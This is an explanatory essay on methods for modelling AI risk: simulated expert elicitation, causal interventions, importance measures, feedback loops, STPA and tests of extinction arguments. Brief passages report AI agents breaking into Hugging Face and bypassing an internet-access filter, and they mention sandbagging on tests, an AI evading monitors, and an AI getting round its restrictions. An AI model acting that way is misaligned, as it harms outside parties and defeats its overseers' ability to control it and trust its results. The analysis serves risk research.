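Nine models with many factors and several levels of AI need thousands of estimates, and a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the team therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, with five invented expert profiles, including a specialist who tests companies' security by attacking them. The team prompted Claude to work out what solving the benchmark task involves, propose an estimate, check it for over- or underconfidence, and then settle on a number. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

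Both humans and simulated experts estimated the ransomware model, so their figures can be compared directly. On probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6 per cent of the humans on average and never more than 15 per cent away. On quantities, they were as much as 70 per cent lower. Such gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts gave half the human figure for each of attackers, attempts and damage, their total would be an eighth of the human total. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in fact sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

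Given this comparison, the eight models without human estimates might have produced much higher results with them. Murray and colleagues say the simulated estimates may be systematically too low. Nobody knows the true values, so we can't tell from the comparison which group was right.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. The evidence may support one answer, but all five experts were the same language model given different job descriptions, so they drew on the same knowledge. A second round of estimates made little difference, whereas human panels usually benefit from discussion. The simulated experts were sometimes inconsistent, predicting less help from an AI that could solve a harder task even though the prompt said it could solve all the easier ones too.

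Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench defined the October 2025 level, so the model was in effect estimating how useful its own abilities would be to criminals. Nothing in the paper suggests that this biased the answers, but it would have been easy to check by getting estimates from another company's model.

In support of the approach, Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts could judge how hard Cybench tasks were, gave higher estimates for more capable AI overall and responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defenders. Their reasoning closely matched that of one of two human groups. The team also argue that language models need only match human forecasters to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper. That argument is strongest for a first pass to identify which factors human experts should examine, and weaker for the numerical estimates, where models and humans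 differ most and the choice between them can change the result tenfold.

### Answers that rise and fall together

The method handles one kind of correlation better than the 2026 bow-tie did. Each simulation uses one expert's answers throughout, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together instead of mixing with an optimist's low ones, and the range of results reflects the experts' different outlooks. But each simulation draws that expert's factors separately, so the expert's errors partly cancel in the results, even though the expert may be wrong about everything at once.

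Correlation between the steps of an attack is harder to account for. The experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded. This assumption captures all the relevant information if an attacker can complete a step only after completing all the earlier ones. But the paper allows the steps to come in a different order from the real attack, so success at the previous step need not imply success at the earlier ones.

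Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of ten steps with probability 0.9, while the rest complete each with probability 0.1. About 17 per cent of attacks then succeed. An expert who considers only the previous step will give the first step a probability of 0.5 and each of the other nine 0.82, which multiply to about 8 per cent. The expert can avoid this error by imagining an attacker who has completed every earlier step.

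Murray and colleagues reply that the benchmark score already accounts for part of the connection between steps, because an AI that helps with one step often helps with others. They could also add a shared parent for the attacker's skill, but left it out to keep the models simple. Testing is a more worrying common cause. If testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, or the AI deliberately performs badly, every factor in all nine models will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty would outweigh any other parameter if they included it.

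### Asking about the outcome directly

An analyst could skip most of this modelling and ask experts how much damage AI-assisted ransomware will do. Murray and colleagues themselves give the strongest reasons for doing so. Experts often know how an attack usually ends without knowing the rate of success at each step, and their overall judgment can include routes the model leaves out. The nine chosen scenarios also leave out whole kinds of attack. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate the same step, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen.

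One expert might imagine an attacker with a stolen password, who gets in with probability 0.8 but spreads through the network with probability 0.2. Another might imagine an attacker who exploits a software flaw, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for the same two steps. Both experts put the chance of a successful attack at 0.16. If an analyst averages their answers step by step, each step has probability 0.5 and the attack has probability 0.25. The SaferAI simulation avoids this error by using one expert's answers at a time. A similar error can still occur if a single expert imagines the password at one step and the software flaw at the next.

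As a compromise, the team stops splitting a step when good data exist on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it. They also avoid steps that overlap or that an attacker could skip. They defend decomposition mainly because it lets a defender see which step limits the attacker and helps two experts who disagree about the total find the factor responsible.

Separate factors are also easier to check against events. One of the OC3 models, for instance, predicts that each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine encryption with data theft once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Companies that monitor these groups should be able to see the increase if it happens. But AI systems and criminals' habits change at the same time, so it would be hard to tell how much of the increase a given level of AI had caused. Murray and colleagues also hope to register predictions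 in advance for experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

None of these arguments shows that decomposition gives a more accurate total. To find out, researchers would have to ask one group of experts for the total and a similar group for the parts, about attacks whose frequency will be known within a year or two, and then compare both results with the actual frequency. The published studies compare human experts with simulated ones, and both groups estimated the parts, so they don't test whether decomposition improves accuracy.

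### A legal duty without an agreed method

These choices matter outside research because regulators have begun to require risk models. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that the European Union's Code of Practice, which supplements the AI Act, asks signatories for both systemic risk modeling and systemic risk estimation. Measure 3.3 of the Code applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models and calls for "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define them. Jackson and colleagues write that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave most of the method unspecified.

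The paper compares the SaferAI method with the threshold network as the two leading proposals but does not choose between them. Its authors include developers of each, so it is well informed about both but is not an outside assessment. After the workshop with 22 experts, it lists questions that either approach would have to answer, grouped under model structure, scope, use of evidence, validation, and governance. It also distinguishes questions that lack data, questions on which researchers disagree about the concepts, and questions that depend on institutions.

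Governance appears on the list because someone has to build the models, check them and keep them up to date. A developer has the best access to its own test results but an interest in a low estimate, while an outside body has less access and less interest in the result being low. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, tiered disclosure and institutions that can maintain the models over time.

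Leaving "state of the art" undefined avoids the risk of requiring a method that researchers were still testing in 2025, but it also makes the duty hard to enforce. A developer could submit a model with a few rough probabilities and no node for competition, defences or the developer's own security, and argue that experts have not agreed on anything better.

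## Comparing upstream and downstream interventions

Regulators and developers want risk models partly to choose between actions, such as a rule that makes testing more reliable and an agreement that slows a race. To compare the two, an analyst has to calculate what each action would change. The result can differ from what the analyst would infer from seeing the same change occur without the action.

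### Seeing a barrier fail and switching it off

In the earlier example, a catastrophe happens only if all three barriers fail. Racing has probability 0.5, each barrier fails with probability 0.35 under racing and 0.05 without it, and the starting risk is 0.0215.

An inspector who finds that the first barrier has failed should, as before, raise the probability of racing to 0.875. The probability of catastrophe becomes

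0.875 × 0.35² + 0.125 × 0.05² = 0.1075.

Now suppose that a regulator orders every developer to switch off the first barrier for a trial, whether or not they are racing. An inspector who knows about the order learns nothing about racing from the missing barrier. Racing keeps its probability of 0.5, and the risk is

0.5 × 0.35² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.0625.

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x as do(x). In his causal models, a function determines each variable from its parents and from background factors. The do-operator replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. High sales are evidence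 of heat and therefore of crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not reduce crime.

The two calculations differ only in their last term. If F₁ is the failure of the first barrier and s is the state of racing,

P(catastrophe | F₁) = Σₛ P(catastrophe | F₁, s) × P(s | F₁)

P(catastrophe | do(F₁)) = Σₛ P(catastrophe | F₁, s) × P(s).

The second formula is correct only if the model's arrows are correct. The barriers might instead fail together because the people who build the filter and the monitoring rely on the test results, so a failed test weakens the other two barriers. In that case, switching off the test would raise the risk to 0.1075. An analyst who knew only how often each combination of barriers had failed couldn't tell which explanation was right.

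The do-operator also assumes that an action has no side effects. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out that a drug may work differently on a patient who has to take it despite religious objections, and say that a model must include such effects explicitly. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that human enhancement, one of the interventions in ASI-PATH, might have the side effect that enhanced humans create an unsafe superintelligence themselves. A safety measure can also have the side effect of making a rival race harder.

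### Halving a failure rate or halving the probability of racing

As before, halving the first barrier's failure rate, both with and without racing, cuts the risk from 0.0215 to 0.01075. If an agreement instead halves the probability of racing, the risk falls to

0.25 × 0.35³ + 0.75 × 0.05³ = 0.0108.

The results are almost equal because nearly all the catastrophes happen under racing. When racing has a weaker effect on the barriers, slowing the race achieves less. In the following table, each barrier fails 20 per cent of the time before any intervention, and racing starts at 0.5.

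| Failure probability with racing / without | Starting risk | One barrier's failure rate halved | Racing cut to 0.25 | Racing cut to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.0080 | 0.0040 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.0095 | 0.0048 | 0.0064 | 0.0058 |
| 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.0140 | 0.0070 | 0.0075 | 0.0062 |
| 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.0215 | 0.0108 | 0.0108 | 0.0087 |

An agreement that cuts racing to 0.2 is worse than the better barrier in the first two rows and better in the last two. So two advisers could agree on how often each barrier fails and what each action would achieve, but still recommend different actions because they disagree about how much racing matters.

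The improvement to the barrier also has to hold when developers are racing. Suppose they add a longer test but skip it when a rival is close. The test halves the barrier's failure rate without racing but leaves it at 0.35 under racing, so the risk falls only from 0.02150 to 0.02147. A trial at a company that isn't racing would overstate the test's benefit.

None of these numbers includes the cost of an action or the chance that somebody can carry it out. Touzet and colleagues describe risk modeling as a way to inform trade-offs between risks, costs and benefits, but the graph covers only the risks. A manual from the software company PTC notes that a slight improvement to a turbine blade may cost far more than a better O-ring. A component also tends to become more expensive to improve as it gets more reliable, so halving its failure rate a second time may cost much more than halving it the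 first time.

Feasibility can also reverse the order. Suppose a developer has a 90 per cent chance of halving its barrier's failure rate, while negotiators have a 10 per cent chance of reaching an agreement that halves the probability of racing. Work on the barrier would reduce that developer's expected risk by 0.0097, compared with 0.0011 for the agreement. But an agreement that covered ten such developers would reduce the expected number of catastrophes by 0.0107, slightly more than one developer could achieve with its barrier. Given the same estimates, a company could reasonably choose to work on its barrier and a government to pursue the agreement.

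### Two importance measures

Engineers often rank the parts of a system before they have a particular action in mind. One measure for this is the Birnbaum measure, which *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) defines as the probability of the top event given that a component has failed, minus the probability of the top event given that it has not. If the top event occurs only when three independent barriers all fail, and each fails with probability 0.2, the measure is 0.2² − 0 = 0.04 for each barrier.

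With racing in the model, the same definition gives 0.1075, partly because a failed barrier is evidence of racing. The do-operator isolates the effect of the barrier itself, which is 0.0625. The corresponding figure for racing is 0.35³ − 0.05³, or about 0.043. The barrier scores higher, although halving its failure rate and halving the probability of racing reduced the risk almost equally. The Birnbaum measure compares a barrier that certainly fails with one that certainly holds, and few real actions make that much difference.

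The Fussell-Vesely measure is the most commonly used importance measure for fault trees, according to *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024). An event's score is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing it occurs, divided by the probability of the top event. The three barriers form a single minimal cut set, so each scores 1 and the measure cannot rank them.

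The measure is more informative for the original cyberattack tree, whose top event has probability 0.0014. The cut set with "testers run out of time" has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, and the one with "the test is flawed" has probability 0.0005. Dividing each by 0.0014 gives lack of time a score of 0.71 and the flawed test a score of 0.36. The filter's failure scores 1 because it is in both cut sets.

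The scores for the two testing problems add up to more than 1 because both problems can occur in the same project. When they do, fixing one would not prevent an attack. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, therefore prefer fractional contribution, the share of the risk that would disappear if the event never happened. The fractional contribution is 0.64 for lack of time and 0.29 for the flawed test.

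A common cause makes even this measure ambiguous. In the beta-factor version of the three-barrier example, one shared event makes all three barriers fail together, with probability 0.0152, and each barrier can also fail separately. If an analyst sets only the first barrier's separate failures to zero, its fractional contribution is about 0.29. If the analyst also removes the shared event, it is 1. Bäckström and colleagues say the choice is open to discussion, and their own software counts only the separate failures. The lower score fits a better-built safeguard that the same hurried staff still operate, while the higher score might fit one that no longer depends on those staff.

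In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) preferred to calculate how each option would change the risk, but accepted importance measures where that is hard. The committee warned that a group of components can matter even when no single member does. If ten safeguards each account for 1 per cent of the risk, through separate accidents, each would rank low, but a deadline that weakened all ten would affect a tenth of the risk.

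### Missing nodes and chosen ranges

A factor with no node in the model cannot be scored, because there is nothing to switch on or off, so in practice it counts as zero. A ranking of the events in ASI-PATH could put escape from containment or a flawed safety theory at the top, but it could not include racing, which has no node.

Omissions also distort the scores of the factors that remain. The committee cited fires and human performance, which reactor models often covered incompletely. In the cyberattack tree, the filter's failure has a fractional contribution of 1. If the analyst added an equally likely path through stolen model weights, the filter's score would fall to about 0.5, even though the filter would be as reliable as before.

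A sensitivity chart ranks inputs by how much the result changes as each input varies across a range, so the ranking depends on the ranges the analyst chooses. If the first barrier's failure rate varies from half to one and a half times its present value, the risk runs from 0.0108 to 0.0323, a spread of 0.0215. Varying the probability of racing between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a spread of only 0.0086, but varying it between 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.0342. Racing can therefore rank above or below the barrier without any change to the model. A narrow range also helped make governance look unimportant in the 2026 bow-tie.

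These ranges usually express how unsure the analyst is about an input, not how much anyone could change it. The question of whether takeoff to superintelligence is possible might well rank first on a sensitivity chart for ASI-PATH. That would be a good reason to study it, but no policy could change the answer.

### Why contributions to the same path do not add up

In the three-barrier example, 99.7 per cent of catastrophes happen under racing, and every catastrophe involves the failure of the first barrier. Racing and the barrier failure are parts of the same accidents, so it would be a mistake to add these percentages or divide the blame between the two. Ending racing would prevent 99.4 per cent of catastrophes (a few would have happened anyway), and a perfect first barrier would prevent all of them.

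The same mistake exaggerates the effect of combining measures. Halving the barrier's failure rate lowers the risk by 0.01075, and halving the probability of racing lowers it by 0.0107. Adding these reductions suggests that the two actions together would almost eliminate the risk, but it would fall only to 0.0054, because each action lowers the risk by half as much once the other has been taken. Laitonen and Niemelä note in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that changing a component's reliability also changes the importance measures, so an analyst should recalculate the ranking after each improvement.

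The SaferAI team divided an increase in cyber risk among its factors using Shapley values, which add up to 100 per cent. The analyst removes the causes in every possible order, credits each cause with the drop in risk when it is removed, and averages these credits across the orders. If racing and the first barrier are the only causes listed, racing gets about 50 per cent. If the analyst also lists the other two barriers, its share drops to 25 per cent. Ending the race would still prevent just as many catastrophes, so the share doesn't measure what an action would achieve.

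### Rankings that survive changes in the model

A model can be badly wrong about the size of a risk and still rank interventions correctly. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may produce very different estimates of annual damage yet rank the same intervention above another. They think consistent rankings may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. They also suggest that rough estimates may be enough for choosing priorities, but that enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative, upper-bound estimates.

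The ranking of interventions should hold when the analyst changes the network's structure as well as its numbers. In the three-barrier network, halving one barrier's failure rate always leaves half the risk. Halving the probability of racing leaves half the risk plus half of whatever risk exists without racing. Improving the barrier therefore reduces risk at least as much, whatever numbers the analyst enters. But if there is a second path to catastrophe, with three more barriers that racing weakens in the same way, the starting risk is 0.0421. Halving the failure rate of one barrier on the first path reduces it to 0.0318, while halving the probability of racing reduces it to 0.0212. The ranking has reversed, which the analyst could not have discovered by varying the inputs to the original network.

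The uncertain gates in ASI-PATH allow the opposite check. In the earlier example, each of four built-in safety measures failed with probability 0.5, as did the measures taken during takeoff. The table shows what happens if developers halve one of those failure probabilities.

| Gate among built-in measures | Gate between built-in and takeoff measures | Failure probability now | After improving one built-in measure | After improving takeoff measures |
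|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| OR | AND | 0.469 | 0.453 | 0.234 |
| AND | OR | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.297 |
| OR | OR | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

With these probabilities, improving the takeoff measures is never the worse choice, whichever gates are right. Other probabilities can reverse the order. If one built-in measure failed with probability 0.9 and both gates were ORs, halving that probability would reduce the total to 0.966, compared with 0.991 from improving the takeoff measures.

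Jackson and colleagues recommend checking whether the order of importance stays the same when experts supply different inputs, but caution that a stable order doesn't prove the model is accurate. Several models can also agree because they all leave out the same path or reaction.

Some interventions can be ranked using only rough estimates. For example, an agreement that cuts the probability of racing from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces risk more than the longer test that developers skip under pressure, whenever racing at least doubles the risk. This holds with one path or two. If the agreement has only a 10 per cent chance of success, racing on a single path must multiply the risk by more than 11 for the agreement to reduce risk more than the test. In the example, racing multiplies the risk by 343, so an analyst could be wrong about that figure by a factor of 30 and still rank the two actions correctly.

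## Feedback, time and missing pathways

The comparison of interventions treated racing as either present or absent, with no change over time, but developers can change course after an accident. Racing may cause an incident, which may lead a government to regulate, and the new rules may slow the race. This causal chain starts and ends with racing, and a Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop.

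### Unrolling a loop over time

If a causal graph contains a loop, multiplying each variable's probability given its parents can produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose that racing and strict regulation are each other's parents. Racing has probability 0.1 under strict regulation and 0.9 without it, while strict regulation has probability 0.9 if developers race and 0.1 if they don't. Each of the four possible combinations then gets probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.36 instead of 1.

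The two tables leave out time. A government reacts to racing it has already seen, and developers react to rules already in force. Jackson and colleagues note that a standard network needs an extension to represent this. A dynamic Bayesian network has a separate copy of each variable for every period, and no arrow runs from a later period to an earlier one. Racing in period one can then affect racing in period two without creating a loop.

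Suppose developers race with probability 0.5 in period one. An incident has probability 0.4 if they race and 0.1 otherwise. Developers who raced keep racing in period two with probability 0.5 after an incident and 0.9 without one. Those who did not race start racing in period two with probability 0.1, whether or not there was an incident.

| Period one | Probability | Probability of racing in period two | Product |
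|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, incident | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Racing, no incident | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| No racing, incident | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| No racing, no incident | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The probability of racing in period two is therefore 0.42. If racers ignored incidents and always continued with probability 0.9, the probability of racing would stay at 0.5. In the example with three barriers, the drop to 0.42 would cut the risk of catastrophe in period two from 0.0215 to 0.0181. If the same probabilities apply in every later period, the probability of racing falls to 0.37 in period three and eventually settles near 0.28.

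The 0.5 for racers who have had an incident already includes the effect of regulation. Suppose an incident leads to strict rules with probability 0.5, and racers continue with probability 0.1 under those rules and 0.9 without them. The average is again 0.5. Giving regulation its own node lets the analyst add a delay. If the rules take effect one period late, racing is still at 0.5 in period two. Long delays are plausible because the people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks mostly don't control the technology. In their paper on risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues warn that public opinion may take a long time to change safety standards for such risks.

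In records from this invented world, incidents would appear to have no effect on later racing. Because 80 per cent of incidents happen under racing, the probability of racing in period two after an incident is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Without an incident it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, which is also 0.42. An incident is evidence that developers are racing, but it also makes them less likely to continue, and with these numbers the two effects cancel. Pearl's do-operator isolates the second effect. Causing an incident would lower the probability of racing in period two to 0.30, and preventing one would raise it to 0.50.

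A safeguard that prevents half the incidents under racing therefore also raises the probability of racing in period two from 0.42 to 0.46, because fewer developers are frightened by an incident. A one-period model leaves this effect out. The safeguard may well still be worth having. If developers conceal half their incidents, the probability also rises to 0.46, but the concealment prevents no harm.

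### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) records that the company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

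On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause for its most capable models.

An unrolled network would lead an analyst to expect an incident, a pause, a restart, another incident and a longer pause. But the network would need periods of about a month, because a network with year-long periods would not show the two-week pause.

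The case doesn't provide a value for the 0.5. It covers one developer, and incidents may not have been the only reason for the pauses. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out a critical level of ability in its next model. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) also links the September pause to different incidents, in which agents probed US government sites over the summer.

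The Associated Press also reports that OpenAI will resume only once it is confident that it has additional safeguards. An incident can lead to better barriers as well as a slower race, so the network should include an arrow from incidents in one period to barrier failures in the next. A pause at OpenAI may not slow the race, however, since a rival might use the time to catch up.

### Longer delays and more actors

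System dynamics is a way of modelling quantities that rise and fall in response to one another, often after a delay. Suppose the intensity of racing, on an invented scale, starts at 20 and grows by 10 points a year. More racing causes more incidents and stricter rules, which take away a fifth of its level each year. If the rules respond at once, racing climbs towards 50 and never exceeds it. If they respond to the level of three years earlier, the equation is

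racing next year = racing this year + 10 − 0.2 × racing three years ago.

Racing then passes 50 in the sixth year and peaks at about 56 in the ninth before it starts to fall. The delay alone causes the overshoot. An analyst could find the same overshoot with a dynamic network, but would have to divide the intensity of racing into levels and assign a probability to each change between them.

An agent-based model simulates each actor separately. One developer might pause after its own incidents, a second might speed up whenever a rival pauses, and a government might act only after three incidents in a year. The modeller can then see whether a pause at one company slows the industry or just changes who leads it. Agent-based models can also include actors who follow habits or make mistakes, whereas each player in the game models chooses its best option.

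This freedom makes the model harder to specify. The two-period example needed six probabilities, so ten developers with six each would need 60, before accounting for how they react to one another. Inputs can also be correlated, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and 60 form 1,770. A system-dynamics model may have fewer inputs, but the modeller has to choose the shape of every equation, and few records exist to show whether rules reduce racing by a fifth or a twentieth.

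Jackson and colleagues say it is technically feasible to copy variables for each period, but that doing so requires more estimates and adds uncertainty. An analyst could instead use a static model and replace it often, though participants in their workshop doubted that the field had the resources to do this. For most purposes, a network with two or three periods seems the better starting point because a reader can still check every number in it by hand. A simulation with 60 inputs can show that a race could rebound after a pause, but that is weak evidence that it would.

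### Accidents in which every part works

Feedback also matters inside a single company, where an accident can happen without anything breaking. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) argues that chain-of-events models work well for losses caused by failures of physical components. Her *STPA Handbook* introduces a method that also accounts for accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, even if none of them failed.

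Suppose a company's monitoring must report dangerous behaviour by an AI agent within 30 minutes, and its managers must then decide within 20 minutes whether to stop the agent. The monitoring takes 25 minutes and the managers take 15, so both meet their targets, and the stop command works. But the agent's change to the company's software takes effect after 30 minutes, and the command arrives after 40. A fault tree with the events "monitoring fails", "managers fail" and "the stop command fails" would record none of these failures.

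STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a machine, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands using a "process model", its beliefs about the state of the process. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, accidents often occur when those beliefs are wrong. The analysis has four steps:

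1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw a control structure that shows who controls what, with which commands and which feedback.
3. For each command, they look for ways it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.
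4. They trace how each unsafe command could come about, for example because feedback was late.

The racing loop can also be drawn this way. A government is the controller, its rules are the commands, and incident reports are the feedback. If developers conceal incidents, the government becomes too optimistic about the industry and may leave weak rules in place, even though every official does their job competently.

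### An analysis of an AI coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* combines STPA with two related methods. It analyses a generic AI developer, reconstructed from developers' public documents. This developer already has access controls, monitoring and human review, and its staff use an agent to write code. The paper sets aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties because they trace accidents to failed parts and assume an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may lack.

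The STPA part found that a stop command could come too late because the signal was delayed or the company's decision procedure was slow. Another part of the study compared the published rules with what a complete control structure would need. The public documents named someone who could expand an AI system's use, but no one with the authority to pause or restrict it. The paper notes that someone with that authority may exist without being named in public, and OpenAI's pauses show that somebody there could order one.

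The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident. In this company, a single policy function sets the rules for the staff, the agent, code review and monitoring. Over months, managers may grant exceptions, remove alerts that never catch anything and leave review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision can be reasonable, but together they weaken all the controls at once.

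FRAM also revealed a feedback loop in the code. The agent writes code and tests, which become part of the standard reviewers use to judge its later work. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch the bias may gradually come to reflect it.

A fault tree could include some of these findings once someone had identified them. For example, "the stop command arrives too late" could be an event under an OR gate. Slow drift is harder to include because no single exception to the rules counts as the failure. An analyst could represent it in a dynamic network as a shared upstream condition that gets slightly worse in each period.

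The paper relies on public descriptions of how the controls should work, so it cannot confirm that drift occurs at any company. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best, which excludes an AI that deliberately evades its monitors. Different analysts could also draw different control structures from the same documents, which makes it hard to accept the claim in *STPA Primer* that STPA finds every cause other techniques find, and more.

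### Using the methods together

STPA can show that a stop command might come too late, but not how likely this is. An analyst could take this scenario from STPA, then use records of past alerts to estimate how often the monitoring and the managers together take more than 30 minutes. Touzet and colleagues favour such a combination. They adapt trees, STPA and Bayesian networks for AI, and want analysts to build scenarios that can be quantified later. Koessler and Schuett also advise companies to use several techniques.

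*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is more skeptical of numerical estimates. It argues that there is no established way to divide loss of control into measurable steps, that no past catastrophe provides a base rate, and that tests of what AI systems are inclined to do are still immature. These are good reasons to distrust a total probability for loss of control, but they apply less to delays that a company can measure. The paper recommends that regulators collect figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number of exceptions to security rules, and an auditor could use the same figures as inputs to a network.

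STPA is less useful for analysing a race between companies. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) provide prompts for finding causes in each part of a control loop, and try them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They say they have not yet fully covered systems without a single controller. A race between developers in several countries has no single controller, because no government can command all of them. Game models or agent-based models suit such a race better.

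### Missing paths and lower bounds

Analysts will probably overlook some routes to catastrophe, however many methods they combine. Suppose the paths in a model have a combined probability of 0.05, counting any overlap only once. If the inputs are right, the true probability of catastrophe is at least 0.05, because unlisted paths can only add to it.

A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable. Suppose a regulator will not tolerate a risk above 1 per cent. If a partial model gives 2 per cent, the risk is too high, provided the model's inputs are right. If it gives 0.5 per cent, the risk could still be above the limit, because the missing paths might add another 3 per cent. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought many current methods may in effect give lower bounds.

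A catch-all node, like those in ASI-PATH, represents missing pathways without describing them. If the analyst gives it a probability of 0.03 and treats it as independent of the listed paths, the total probability rises from 0.05 to 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.079. But the 0.03 has to come from outside the model. Past incidents provide a rough check on whether the list is complete. If 5 of a developer's last 20 incidents followed no path on its list, the list is clearly incomplete, although frequent minor incidents may have different causes from rare catastrophes.

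The inputs are also harder to get right than they look. Leaving out a path to harm makes the risk estimate too low, while leaving out people's efforts to correct a danger can make it too high. For example, an analyst who ignored developers' reactions to incidents would put the probability of racing in period two at 0.50 instead of 0.42 and overstate the risk. A model that omits both could be wrong in either direction.

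### Whether a model could test the argument for extinction

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that an AI pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a model would have to include before we could learn anything from it about the arguments for that hypothesis.

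They explain their approach with a rocket that points straight at the Moon. Somebody argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stays still cannot test this argument, however accurate it is in other respects. For extinction, the corresponding argument is that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take the world apart for resources, that people would not survive this, and that restrictions would not hold a sufficiently powerful AI. A model that could test it must meet four conditions:

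- Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, cannot be basic elements of the model. A model with two actions called "help" and "harm" would already assume that the AI's designers can tell them apart.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost any part of its environment.
- The model must include outcomes that represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one realistic way around its restrictions. It might work through other people or institutions, copy itself, tamper with a restriction that is part of its environment, or use something its designer did not know about.

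The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. A rigorous proof would require experts to find the AI's best strategies and show that nothing much better exists. That is possible for toy problems and some forms of poker, but each of the four conditions makes it harder. The alternative is to run experiments, but these may require ever more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

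The fault trees and chains of premises in earlier sections fail the first condition. For example, Baum and colleagues used 0.9 for Bostrom's view of human attempts at safe goals. That number represents how convincing his argument is supposed to be, but multiplying it by other numbers doesn't test the argument. This is a problem only if somebody presents the tree's result as independent evidence that Bostrom is right, since the tree can still show how much depends on his claim.

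Kovarik and colleagues' conclusion is tentative. They infer the difficulty from the complexity that each condition seems to add, and don't prove that a suitable model would be impossible to analyse. They also assume an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, which may never exist. They allow that researchers might divide the question into smaller problems and study each with a manageable model.

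Some of those smaller problems are already observable. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about whether restrictions can contain capable agents, though not about what an AI with unlimited power would do. It also fits the worry about experiments, because nobody could have observed the attack until OpenAI had built agents that could carry it out.
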